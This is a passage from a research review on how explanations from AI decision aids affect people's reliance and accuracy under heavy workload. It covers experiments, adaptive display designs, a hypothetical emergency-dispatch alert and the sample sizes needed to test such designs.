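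Other experiments show that explanations can help with hard decisions. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI's help. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the more advanced explanations were particularly effective in those cases.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an even larger benefit on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and adding the AI's estimated probabilities did not help (47.0%). Explanations by experts raised the score to 55.5%, and explanations by a language model raised it to 72.5%, the only score higher than the AI's own. With the language model's explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and reached the right answer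 on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong.

LSAT questions have definite answers, and all the information needed is on the page, so a reader can check each step of a written argument against the question. This is harder to do with a list of influential words. The result suggests that reasoning people can check helps them more than a display of what influenced the AI. It does not show that written explanations are generally better, because the best form of support differed between tasks in the same study.

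### Displays that add work

People can skip a paragraph, but information that is always on the screen may take up their attention anyway. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this with 24 US Army aviators, who each did four sessions of a simulation with four simultaneous flight tasks. An automated system could take over tasks based on a model of the aviator's workload. In only two of the sessions, a display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions. The researchers also varied whether the aviators could choose to hand over a task or the system took it without their approval.

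The researchers had expected the more transparent display to reduce workload, but it increased workload (p = 0.002) and made the aviators worse at managing several tasks at once and monitoring the systems. The aviators also understood the situation less well and were less able to predict what would happen next (p = 0.005). Results were worst when the system showed its reasons and took over tasks without asking, and best when it showed less and the aviators could choose.

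The workload measure combined ratings, performance and bodily signals, including pupil size and eye movements. Extra text changes where people look even if it does not tire them, so the eye measures alone would be weak evidence about workload. The fall in comprehension is more worrying because the display was supposed to improve it. One possible reason, based on multiple resource theory, is that the explanation needed the same focal vision the aviators were already using to read several flight displays. Vogl and colleagues suggest showing such information only in certain phases of flight or on request.

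In most earlier research, more transparent automation did not slow people down or increase their workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites several reviews that found this and also found that people used more transparent automation more accurately. In the paper's own experiment, 131 students had to choose the better of two plans for sending uncrewed vehicles on missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Each student did 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a fuller one, which also showed the environmental factors the aid had considered and how they would affect each plan. With the fuller display, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload.

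The two displays probably had opposite effects because one reduced the work and the other added to it. The students had to compare fuel use, other capabilities and environmental conditions before choosing a plan, and the fuller display did part of that comparison for them. The aviators already had four tasks, and information about the automation gave them something more to follow. In the inequality, t should therefore be the reading time minus any time the explanation saves, and it may have been negative for the students. The students had only one task, so their results do not show what would happen if they also had to fly an aircraft.

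Faster decisions can also mean that people check the advice less. In two earlier experiments by the same group, transparency helped people accept correct advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice, and made them more inclined to agree overall. In a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested a much shorter kind of explanation. About half the students saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. This took almost no time to read and should have helped them recognize when q was high. When confidence was lower, these students rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the correct advice and took longer to decide. Overall, they used the advice no more accurately than students who never saw the aid's confidence.

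The fuller display did not help the students more on low-confidence missions than on others, as it should have if low confidence had prompted them to study the aid's reasons. Some may have treated low confidence as a reason to disagree rather than to check. Pilots in a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter commonly did this with an aid for detecting ice on the aircraft, and rejected correct advice as a result. When there are only two options, even advice that is right 60% of the time is better than its opposite, unless the person has other evidence.

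Researchers can miss such drawbacks if they measure only accuracy. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, compared types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator by measuring performance, workload, trust, awareness of the situation and people's preferences. Measuring all of these in the same people can show whether a type of explanation that improves decisions, or that users like, also leaves them less attention for the rest of the task.

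### Explanations that persuade

Reading an explanation can also make a decision worse. Someone who was about to reject wrong advice may find the reasons for it convincing. The d in the inequality is the chance that an explanation reveals an error minus the chance that it leads the person to accept one. If the second chance is larger, d is negative, and the person would do better to skip the explanation however much time they have.

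A field experiment with 228 evaluators illustrates the risk. For *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. The evaluators screened 48 real proposals for a health equity competition to decide which should go on to the next round. They worked alone, with pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, or with such recommendations plus a written rationale for each. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of these three conditions.

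Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal when they had either form of AI help. When the AI's recommendation rested on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts in the proposal, the rationale made no significant difference. When the recommendation rested on subjective criteria, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. As with the biographies, people seem easier to persuade when they have less to check.

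Expertise did not reduce the effect, although Lane and colleagues defined experts loosely, as the 72 evaluators who worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The result still fits the idea that experience protects people mainly when it lets them find a specific fault. An expert can find a wrong reading on an ECG, but a claim that a proposal is not innovative enough contains no obvious equivalent of that error.

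The data on mouse movements were more encouraging. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with a rationale. Closer reading may have helped them find mistakes, but evaluators who already disagreed may also have clicked more to justify their decision.

The quality of the decisions is harder to judge because nobody knows which ventures would have succeeded, so the researchers used an independent expert panel as their standard. In a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), they report that AI recommendations improved on human screening with or without rationales, but that the rationales added no further benefit. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in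 the newest version only the recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Rationales led evaluators to reject more proposals that the panel would have advanced.

The versions differ on whether advice with a rationale is better than no advice, so that comparison is uncertain. In all of them, rationales made evaluators follow the advice more often but did not improve their decisions. The language model wrote each rationale to fit its recommendation, and the rationale may not describe how the model reached that recommendation. Evaluators who found the reasoning coherent therefore learned little about whether the recommendation was right.

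*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations were. People who saw only the AI's predictions followed correct ones more often than wrong ones, so they could to some extent tell the two apart. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve.

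This does not rule out a small gain in accuracy. If an AI is right 80% of the time and an explanation makes people follow 5 percentage points more of both its correct and its wrong advice, their accuracy on two-option decisions rises by 3 points, which researchers could easily miss in an experiment. But people could get the same gain by agreeing with the AI a little more often, without reading explanations. The explanations also caused large differences in how long decisions took, and a doctor with patients waiting would lose any extra time even if the explanation didn't help her find a mistake.

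## Designing explanations for people under pressure

Designers can change what an explanation contains, how long it is and when it appears. They can also have the AI withhold advice on some cases, show a warning instead of reasons, or adjust the display to how busy the user is. Researchers have tested several of these changes on people, but seldom when those people were overloaded.

### What the user needs to know

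In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) propose designing explanations by working backwards from the decisions a person has to make. Their framework uses situation awareness, a concept from aviation psychology that covers perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The corresponding explanations tell the user what the AI did, why, and what it would do next or in other circumstances.

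An analyst can decide what an explanation should include by listing the user's goals, then the decisions each goal requires, and then the information each decision requires. Sanneman and Shah give the example of an engineer who looks after a rover on another planet. She needs to know the battery level, the power required to reach the next site, and whether enough will be left for the work there. A tester can freeze a simulated mission at random moments and ask her for this information.

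For the doctor, the same analysis would list the AI's recommendation to discharge, its reason, and the finding that would have changed its answer. She could know all of this and still not know whether the AI was right. Sanneman and Shah acknowledge that awareness of the AI is only one part of awareness of the situation. For each decision, a designer should therefore also include the evidence that would contradict the AI and where to look for it.

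*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) argues, partly from interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, that explanations should use the terms of the user's profession. A nurse can do little with a list of weights such as "age +0.12, kidney function +0.15", but could check a clinical reason for changing a dose. However, the paper also favours plausibility in context over full detail about the algorithm where that seems appropriate. A language model can also write a plausible clinical reason for a wrong dose, so familiar wording helps the nurse verify the advice only if it names a fact that the nurse can look up.

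Sanneman and Shah treat workload as a limit on both the size of each explanation and the number a person receives in a given period. A designer who shortens every explanation but shows one for each of fourteen patients may still overload the doctor. Shortening also has risks. Sanneman and Shah cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which completeness mattered more than brevity for accuracy and trust. They did not test whether people decide better with explanations designed using SAFE-AI, their method for deciding what to show.

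### A short cue with detail behind it

A common compromise is to show a short cue and let the user open the full explanation. This fits the finding that people skip explanations when they expect reading them to take more effort than it's worth, but for the same reason busy users may never open the full explanation. None of the experiments described here measured how often users open it. The emergency doctors opened an AI tool less and less as their shifts went on, which suggests that users under pressure may do the same with explanations.

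Suppose a cue reveals 35% of the AI's errors and the full explanation reveals 50%. A doctor who opens the full explanation for one patient in ten, without knowing which patients need it, would catch 36.5% of the errors. If the designer moved one useful fact into the cue so that it revealed 40% of the errors, she would catch that many without opening anything. With the original cue, she would have to open the full explanation for a third of her patients to catch as many.

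The cue should therefore contain whatever is most likely to expose a mistake. A doctor who reads "Discharge: no change found in the leads over the front of the heart" knows where to look, and a glance at the trace could show her that the AI is wrong, whereas "Low risk: discharge" gives her nothing to check. However, if the AI missed a change in another part of the trace, the more specific cue draws her attention away from it. Information about how developers tested the AI or how it weighs its inputs can stay behind a button, since she can read it when she has more time.

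### Making people answer or think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts people and makes them think before they continue, such as showing the advice only after the person has answered. Swaroop and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this order reduced overreliance. Forcing steps helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so they may be least useful to the people who most need prompting to think.

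Such steps also take time, as showing advice after people's own answers did in the alien puzzles. People in the 2021 experiment also often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026). A doctor who finds a step frustrating may stop using the system, or click any answer to get past it. Clicking through is harder to notice, because the system will still record that she answered first every time.

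Ghosh and colleagues compared two forcing prompts in AI-assisted writing. The 214 participants each reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, for example a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

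People prompted to look for assumptions overrelied on the AI less than those prompted to consider "what if" (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). Neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt at all, and combining them did not help further. Participants found the "what if" prompt more helpful, so choosing the prompt they preferred would have led to more overreliance. Reported workload did not differ detectably between the groups.

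A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the first as published. In the second analysis, the assumptions group had less than half the odds of an accurate judgement compared with people who had no prompt (odds ratio 0.45), although that group had the highest accuracy in the raw figures. It also reversed the difference between tasks, so that people appeared more accurate when the plan contained an error. One possible explanation is that the researchers coded accurate and inaccurate answers the wrong way round in this model. If so, the assumptions prompt did better than no prompt.

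A forcing step is easiest to justify when an error would be serious and hard to undo, and when the person has enough time to think about the step rather than complete it mechanically. Asking what the AI has assumed gives people something to compare with the case, whereas asking what would happen if a step in the advice failed can lead them to imagine consequences without checking whether that step is right.

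### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI can also abstain, which means withholding its advice on some cases. Developers mainly want it to withhold advice that is probably wrong. Abstaining also leaves people with fewer recommendations to consider, which might keep them more willing to consider the rest.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested the second idea with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two decisions in the middle of the session. Everyone received advice on the last two, and the researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

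Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the other participants, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, but this drop could be due to chance. The effect differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016). It depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how often their first answers were right.

Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in self-rated experts' acceptance of advice. When the AI advised them every time, the share of wrong first answers that they changed to its recommendation fell from 57% to 41% during the session. With the abstaining AI, this share rose slightly. These experts also reported less mental effort with the abstaining AI. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to this reduced effort, but in their own analysis it explains only about 2 percentage points of the rise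 in acceptance.

All of the AI's advice in this experiment was correct, and it abstained at random, so the results show how willing people were to follow advice but not how well they judged it. People who become more receptive to correct advice might become more receptive to wrong advice too. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Noti and Chen that gives better evidence for withholding doubtful advice. People predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and they did better when a program showed the AI's advice only where the AI was more likely than they were to be right.

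How much abstention can help depends on the user's workload. Suppose an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases withholds its advice on 20 of the 100, including 12 where it would have been wrong. With the advice, the rested user from the first section would get 74% of those 20 cases right and the loaded user 54%. Abstention helps only if they would do better alone. The loaded user only has to beat 54%, because she would have followed most of the wrong advice, but she may be too hurried to do much better than guess. On a busy evening, abstention therefore works best if the doctor can pass the case to a colleague.

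The display also has to show when the AI couldn't assess a case. People who use an alert system learn to take the absence of an alert as a sign that the AI found no problem, so they may otherwise assume that a patient it couldn't assess has been cleared.

### Warnings in place of reasons

A warning tells people that the advice may be wrong without explaining how the AI reached it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial in which 72 physicians worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated these ratings by averaging across three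 language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings made no difference on the three sound cases, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. This is one of the more promising results for busy workplaces, because a colour takes almost no time to read. But the trial did not compare busy physicians with unhurried ones, and its design could not separate the effects of the traffic light and the general accuracy figure.

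The deliberate errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. The researchers put these errors into the recommendations, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a real case causes ChatGPT to make an error, the other models may make it too.

Suppose that 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 14 of them and for 8 correct ones. A doctor who checked only the red cases and caught every error among them would follow 6 wrong recommendations. If the models made more of the same mistakes as the AI, and the light turned red for only 6 of the wrong recommendations, she would follow 14. The rested user, who has no warnings and follows 40% of wrong advice, would follow only 8. An unreliable light could therefore lead a careful doctor to make more errors, because she would assume that green cases need no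 check.

The doctor cannot tell what is wrong from a red light, even a reliable one, and she may reject the advice, as the pilots with the icing aid did. Telling her where to look would take only a few more words and would give her something to do other than reverse the recommendation.

### Displays that adapt to the user

An adaptive system would change the explanation as the user's workload changed. It would keep estimating how much the user could take in, using signals such as heart rate, eye movements or the number of waiting cases, and adjust the length, timing or form of the explanation to match.

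In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose such a loop for emergency response, called the adaptive explainability trust framework (AXTF). Sensors would record brain activity, heartbeat, sweating, gaze and facial expression. Software would turn these signals into levels of workload, stress and emotion, then combine those levels with the AI's recent performance to estimate the user's trust.

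The estimate uses fuzzy logic, in which a measurement can belong partly to two categories. A workload of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as two-thirds "medium" and one-third "high", so the rules for both apply in part. Under one rule, high workload, high stress and negative emotion together indicate low trust. The system might then replace a detailed display with a spoken message of two or three seconds, such as "Clear path detected. High certainty."

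Fernando and colleagues have not tested the framework on people, and its main goal of raising trust is a poor one for someone under pressure. In the cockpit experiments, trust and checking both fell when steering became harder, so a system that treated overload as distrust would reassure users just when they were checking least. Fernando and colleagues even suggest using reassuring explanations and signs of confidence to recover trust after the AI has performed badly. It would be safer to tell users about the poor performance and give them something to check.

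Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, model how explanations might wear people down. Their main variable, A, is the user's sense of control over her decisions, and I is the amount of explanation she receives. Over a short time dt, A changes by

dA = μ(I)·A·dt + σ·A·dW, with μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

The term with dW represents random ups and downs in attention, and σ sets their size. With little explanation, μ is positive and the sense of control tends to grow. As I increases, μ falls faster and faster and eventually becomes negative. The user gives up on the AI when A drops to a boundary B, which is lower for people with more working memory. If A starts at A₀, the average time until this happens is

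ln(A₀/B) / (σ²/2 − μ(I))

provided that μ(I) is less than σ²/2. For illustration, let μ₀, β and γ all be 0.02 per minute, σ be 0.1, and B be half of A₀. A user who gets the maximum amount of explanation (I = 1) gives up after 28 minutes on average. At 80% of the maximum she lasts 50 minutes, and at 40% she may never give up.

In Margondai and Mouloua's model, the best policy is to show explanations when the user's sense of control is high and little load has built up, and to withhold them when the user is depleted. In simulations, this policy outperformed always showing the maximum amount of explanation and always showing the minimum. But the model assumes that explanations drain the sense of control and that too much information lowers the quality of decisions, so the simulations cannot confirm either assumption. The model also has no variable for the chance that the AI is wrong about a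 particular case, so a depleted user would get as little information about a doubtful recommendation as about a safe one.

The closest evidence from people comes from a retrospective analysis by Swaroop and colleagues of who benefited from which order of advice. Under time pressure, seeing the advice after giving their own answer helped habitual overreliers on hard puzzles. The other participants were about as accurate on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first, and they finished sooner. An adaptive system could therefore require only overreliers to answer first, and only on hard cases. Among participants who received a mix of arrangements, puzzles took 23 seconds longer when the advice came after their answer than when it came first. If half the users were overreliers and half the cases were hard, this rule would delay a quarter of decisions, adding an average of about 6 seconds per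 decision overall.

Swaroop and colleagues did not build such a system. They also knew which recommendations were bad, which made overreliers easy to identify. A hospital often learns this late or never, so it would have to use practice cases with known errors to find its overreliers.

### Objections to adaptation

A system can misread the user's state, since a raised heart rate may come from mental effort, fear or climbing stairs. Suppose an operator is overloaded 10% of the time, and the sensors detect 80% of those moments but also flag 20% of the others. Only about 31% of the flagged moments would be real overload. In the rest, the system would take information away from someone who had time to use it. The system could instead count the waiting cases, which requires no sensors. A count measures task load rather than workload, so it would treat a novice and a veteran alike, but users could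 see why the display had changed.

A changing display is a distraction. A person who knows where to find a piece of information loses time when it moves, and this delay does the most harm when the person is overloaded. Designers can limit the harm by using only two or three layouts, keeping each item in the same place, switching layouts only between cases and letting the user switch back. The army aviators did best when the system showed less and they could choose when to hand over a task, which somewhat supports leaving the user in control.

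Sensors also raise privacy concerns. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians about AI. Thirteen were unsure how it would handle sensitive patient data, and two worried that managers would use it for surveillance. Recording stress and fatigue would give managers more to monitor, and staff who feared this might avoid the system. Hou and colleagues recommend that clinicians control how their data are shared.

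The most serious objection to adaptive displays is that they could remove reasons when errors are most likely to get through. Busy people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, and a surge in work may also bring unusual cases or poor data that cause more of them. An adaptive display should therefore cut descriptions of how the AI works before it cuts evidence that could contradict the AI. It should also adjust to how doubtful and serious the case is, as well as how busy the user is. If the evidence is too complicated for a short cue, the case needs more time or a second person.

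### An alert in an ambulance dispatch room

The ambulance clinicians said that information in their work is often unreliable even before any AI is involved. Nineteen of the 25 said that messages become distorted between the caller, the dispatcher and the crew. One said that dispatchers in New York use the same category for an injured toe and an amputation. Almost all the devices that crews use require their eyes and hands, which they also need for the patient. Fifteen of the clinicians feared that AI would add to their mental load or distract them.

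Hou and colleagues suggest that AI should only collect data during the most serious calls, offer optional help in moderate ones and make active suggestions in minor ones. They also suggest alerts for things that crews may overlook when stress narrows their attention, which is most likely in the most serious calls. The two ideas conflict unless the AI's only alerts in those calls are about dangerous omissions. Neither idea has been tested in a trial, and both come from interviews with crews, not dispatchers. Crews might welcome a spoken alert because it leaves their eyes free, but for dispatchers it would compete with the caller's voice, which they most need to hear.

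An AI that listens to emergency calls could alert the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. For example, a man might phone because his father has collapsed and is "snoring". Gasping after a cardiac arrest can sound like snoring, so an operator who thinks the father is asleep may give the call too low a priority. If 10 of 1,000 calls involve a cardiac arrest, and the AI flags 8 of those along with 40 other calls, only one alert in six is correct. The operator can check an alert by asking whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. If this takes ten seconds, checking all 48 alerts takes eight minutes.

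The alert has three short parts: "Possible cardiac arrest", the word "snoring" from the call, and the question to ask. It appears immediately because making the operator record her own judgement first would take time the patient may not have. The AI also sometimes recommends lowering a call's priority. A mistaken recommendation of this kind could leave a dying patient waiting, so the operator has to record her own judgement before she sees it.

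In a quiet hour, a trained operator reads the alert, asks the question and sends an ambulance. After the call, she can open the details and replay the passage that triggered the alert. In training, she heard calls in which the AI missed a cardiac arrest because of background noise, so when a caller is hard to hear, she asks about breathing even if no alert appears.

During a surge, the same operator has twenty calls waiting. Because the queue is long, the display switches to its short form between calls. The probability estimate and the links to further detail disappear from the main screen, but all three parts of the alert remain, because without the caller's word and the question she would have only a verdict to accept or ignore. The AI also stops recommending lower priorities, because she has too little time to form her own view first. Those decisions go to a supervisor, which is the weakest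 part of the design, because a surge is when staff most need to decide which calls can wait, and there may be no supervisor to spare.

She may also start to ignore the alerts, since five out of six are false. A stricter setting might flag 6 of the 10 cardiac arrests and only 12 other calls, so one alert in three would be correct, but the AI would miss two more arrests. The change would be worthwhile only if she was ignoring more than a quarter of the correct alerts under the old setting and acted on all of them under the new one. Better wording in the alert would not settle which setting to use.

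A new recruit needs different help even when he is no busier than she is. He knows less about breathing sounds, so it makes sense for him to follow more of the alerts, but he is also less likely to notice when the AI is wrong. His supervisor therefore reviews every recommendation to lower a priority. He may also assume that a call without an alert is safe, although 2 of the 952 calls without one are cardiac arrests. When poor sound prevents the AI from judging a call, his screen reads "Not assessed: poor sound" instead of staying blank.

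In quiet hours, the recruit practises on recorded calls, so he can answer before seeing the AI's advice without keeping a patient waiting. In some recordings the AI makes a mistake, and he learns immediately whether he caught it. He also practises with the short display and a simulated queue, so he doesn't have to learn a new screen during his first surge.

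## Testing explanations under realistic conditions

The alert for the dispatch room is only a design, and its developer would have to test it. The cheapest way is to pay volunteers to listen to recorded calls at home and decide whether each patient is in cardiac arrest. They would have no queue of callers, no radio to answer and no fear that someone might die. Even if the full alert helped them catch the AI's mistakes, it might not help an operator with twenty calls waiting.

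### Guessing the AI's answer

Researchers often test explanations with a proxy task, which stands in for the real decision. In a common one, people see an explanation and predict the AI's answer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared this task with the decision itself. Both of its online experiments used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half of the photographs, it explained its answer by showing four meals that it classed as similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

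In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. When asked which AI they would rather use to judge meals, 62% chose the one that showed similar meals. In the other experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation and judged the meals themselves. Of those who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient list.

That preference was a poor guide to performance. People trusted the ingredient list more and found it more helpful, but when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer only 48% of the time with the list, compared with 63% with similar meals. The proxy task had shown no difference in accuracy between the two explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and found the same pattern.

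They think the tasks gave different results because people must study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can ignore it when making a decision. If so, proxy tasks should be most misleading about busy users, who have the most reason to ignore explanations. For the doctor, a proxy task would be to predict the AI's reading of an ECG. She could become very good at that and still make mistakes about which patients to send home.

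Asking people to think aloud may cause a similar distortion. Eleven people judged the meals while describing their thoughts, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the proxy task had. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations, though eleven people are too few to be sure. A tester who asks the doctor to talk through her decisions may add a cognitive forcing step that she would not have at work.

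### Long runs of similar cases

Study volunteers usually make dozens of similar decisions in a row, which could make them careless. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* with 47 people, who each did 50 cases of the biography task described earlier. Some did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart, using links sent to their phones. About half the people in each group saw highlighted words. Every set of five biographies contained exactly one wrong recommendation, so the researchers could follow overreliance over time.

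Over the single session, overreliance on the AI rose from about 47% in the first set to 60% in the last, while the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10, according to the fitted trend. Practice could explain some of the extra speed, but not why people followed more wrong advice.

Short sessions did not clearly solve the problem. Over the ten sessions, overreliance fell slightly among people who saw no explanations but rose among those who did. Zhang and colleagues warn that the groups were too small to read much into this difference. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may have annoyed them more than they rested them. People may come to trust an AI over time however researchers arrange the work.

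A long series of cases is realistic for some jobs. A radiologist may read scans all afternoon, but the doctor sees each recommendation between conversations, phone calls and other tasks. An experimenter should match the pace and interruptions of the job being studied. In the experiment with coding agents, testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Overreliance should therefore be reported separately for early and late cases, because a single average would hide a decline in checking.

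### Errors that are too common

Experimenters also tend to make the AI wrong more often than a good product would be. It was wrong on 25% of the meals and 20% of the biographies, and physicians in the trials with deliberate errors received flawed advice on half their cases. People who see a mistake every few minutes have good reason to keep checking. If an aid at work is wrong in only 2% of cases, they may stop checking, so an experiment with many errors could underestimate overreliance.

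Average accuracy would hide most of the harm from following wrong advice. If an AI is right in 98% of two-option decisions, a person who follows 95% of its correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice is right 94.3% of the time. If she instead follows 75% of the wrong advice, her accuracy falls only to 93.6%, but over 10,000 decisions she follows 150 wrong recommendations instead of 80.

Copying the real error rate is seldom practical. With 50 cases and an error rate of 2%, participants would see one wrong recommendation on average, and 36% would see none. In the Berlin experiments, every participant therefore saw a long run of correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. This design yields only one observation of overreliance per person, so it needs many more people. Another option is to give some participants an aid with frequent errors and others an aid with rare ones. If both groups follow the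 same share of wrong advice, the researcher can apply the laboratory figures to a more accurate aid with some confidence.

### A test for the dispatch room

A better test of the cardiac arrest alert would use emergency operators. Experienced operators and recruits should form separate groups, because they may need different things from an explanation. Within each group, the researcher would randomly assign people to see either an alert with only the words "Possible cardiac arrest" or one that also includes the caller's word and the question to ask.

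The researcher would then test each type of alert under every combination of workload and training, eight in all. Half of the operators with each alert would face a short queue and half a long one. Within each of these groups, half would have practised with calls where the AI failed, and the rest would only have been warned that it can fail. Other operators would work without the AI, with short and long queues, to show how much the longer queue alone harms decisions.

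Each operator should face only one queue length, because habits can carry over from one length to the other, as they did in the alien puzzles. The researcher should also leave at least a few days between training and the test, since a lesson that operators forget within a week is of little use.

Everyone would have the same secondary task, such as recording ambulance positions from radio messages, so that something competes for their attention even when the queue is short. This task could also show whether the full alert helps operators reject the AI's mistakes but makes them miss more radio messages.

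The results should include the separate shares of correct and false alerts that operators followed, the share of cardiac arrests they missed when the AI gave no alert, the time until an ambulance left, and how much operators used the explanation. Use of the explanation is unusually easy to measure here, because a recording shows whether the operator asked the question the alert suggested. For the doctor, opening an explanation would be weaker evidence that she used it, so the researcher would have to ask her afterwards what the ECG had shown. Separate ratings of mental demand, time pressure and stress would show whether the long queue had changed what operators experienced.

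### Why interactions need large samples

This experiment tests whether the alert's benefit depends on workload. Detecting such a dependence, called a statistical interaction, usually takes far more people than detecting an average benefit.

A study with just two factors, explanation and workload, could divide N people equally among the four combinations. If scores within each combination have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent scores has a variance of σ²/n, and the variance of a difference between two averages is the sum of their variances.

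The main effect of the explanation compares everyone who had it with everyone who did not. Each side has N/2 people, so

variance of the main effect = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

The interaction is the explanation's benefit under light load minus its benefit under heavy load. It involves four averages, each from only N/4 people, so

variance of the interaction = 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N.

The interaction estimate has four times the variance of the main effect estimate, so its standard error is twice as large. Measuring an interaction as large as the main effect with the same relative precision takes four times as many people. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, its standard error must be halved again, which takes 16 times as many people as measuring the main effect.

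The table shows results for the case where σ is 10 percentage points and the explanation improves accuracy by 5 points on average. In that case, an experiment needs about 125 people for an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit at the usual 5% significance level.

| Benefit under light load | Benefit under heavy load | Interaction | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
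| 10 points | 0 points | 10 points | 125 |
| 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 5 points | 500 |
| 6.25 points | 3.75 points | 2.5 points | 2,000 |

If an explanation stops working completely under heavy load, that loss is as easy to detect as the explanation's average benefit. A hospital would also want to know if the explanation lost two thirds of its benefit, but an experiment needs 500 people to detect that. Finding no significant interaction with 125 people therefore doesn't show that the explanation works equally well under heavy load. The biography experiment had 47 people, so it had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it was at least about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large.

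Studying overreliance takes even more participants, because each one sees few wrong recommendations. Suppose people follow 40% of wrong recommendations on average, and their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If each participant sees six wrong recommendations, chance raises the standard deviation of the measured rates to about 27 points, and detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 920 participants. If each sees twelve, it takes about 710.

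Adding training as a third factor does not reduce the precision of the comparisons already described, because each still uses every participant. Testing whether training preserves the explanation's benefit under heavy load is much harder. The estimate of that three-way interaction has a variance of 64σ²/N, so detecting it takes 16 times as many participants as detecting a main effect of the same size.

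Showing each person both kinds of explanation, in random order, would reduce the number of participants needed. If each person's two scores correlate at 0.5, and each score is as precise as before, detecting the 5-point interaction between explanation and workload would take about 125 people instead of 500. But operators who have learned to ask the suggested question may keep asking it after the alert stops showing it. Few regions have even 125 emergency operators to spare, so several dispatch centres would probably have to run the experiment together. The researcher could also compare a very short queue with a very long one, since a stronger contrast should produce a larger interaction.

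### From the simulator to real patients

Even a good simulation leaves out some reasons why people ignore an aid. For example, a program may take too long to open, or the colleague holding the tablet may not want to interrupt. Small evaluations with real patients can reveal such problems before a large trial. DECIDE-AI, a guideline published by Vasey and colleagues in 2022, covers how to report these evaluations. Its checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Under the guideline, researchers should describe the users, how they learned to use the system, how often they agreed with it, what errors occurred and how their use changed with practice. Because the guideline covers only reporting, researchers can follow it and still evaluate a system only when workload is low.

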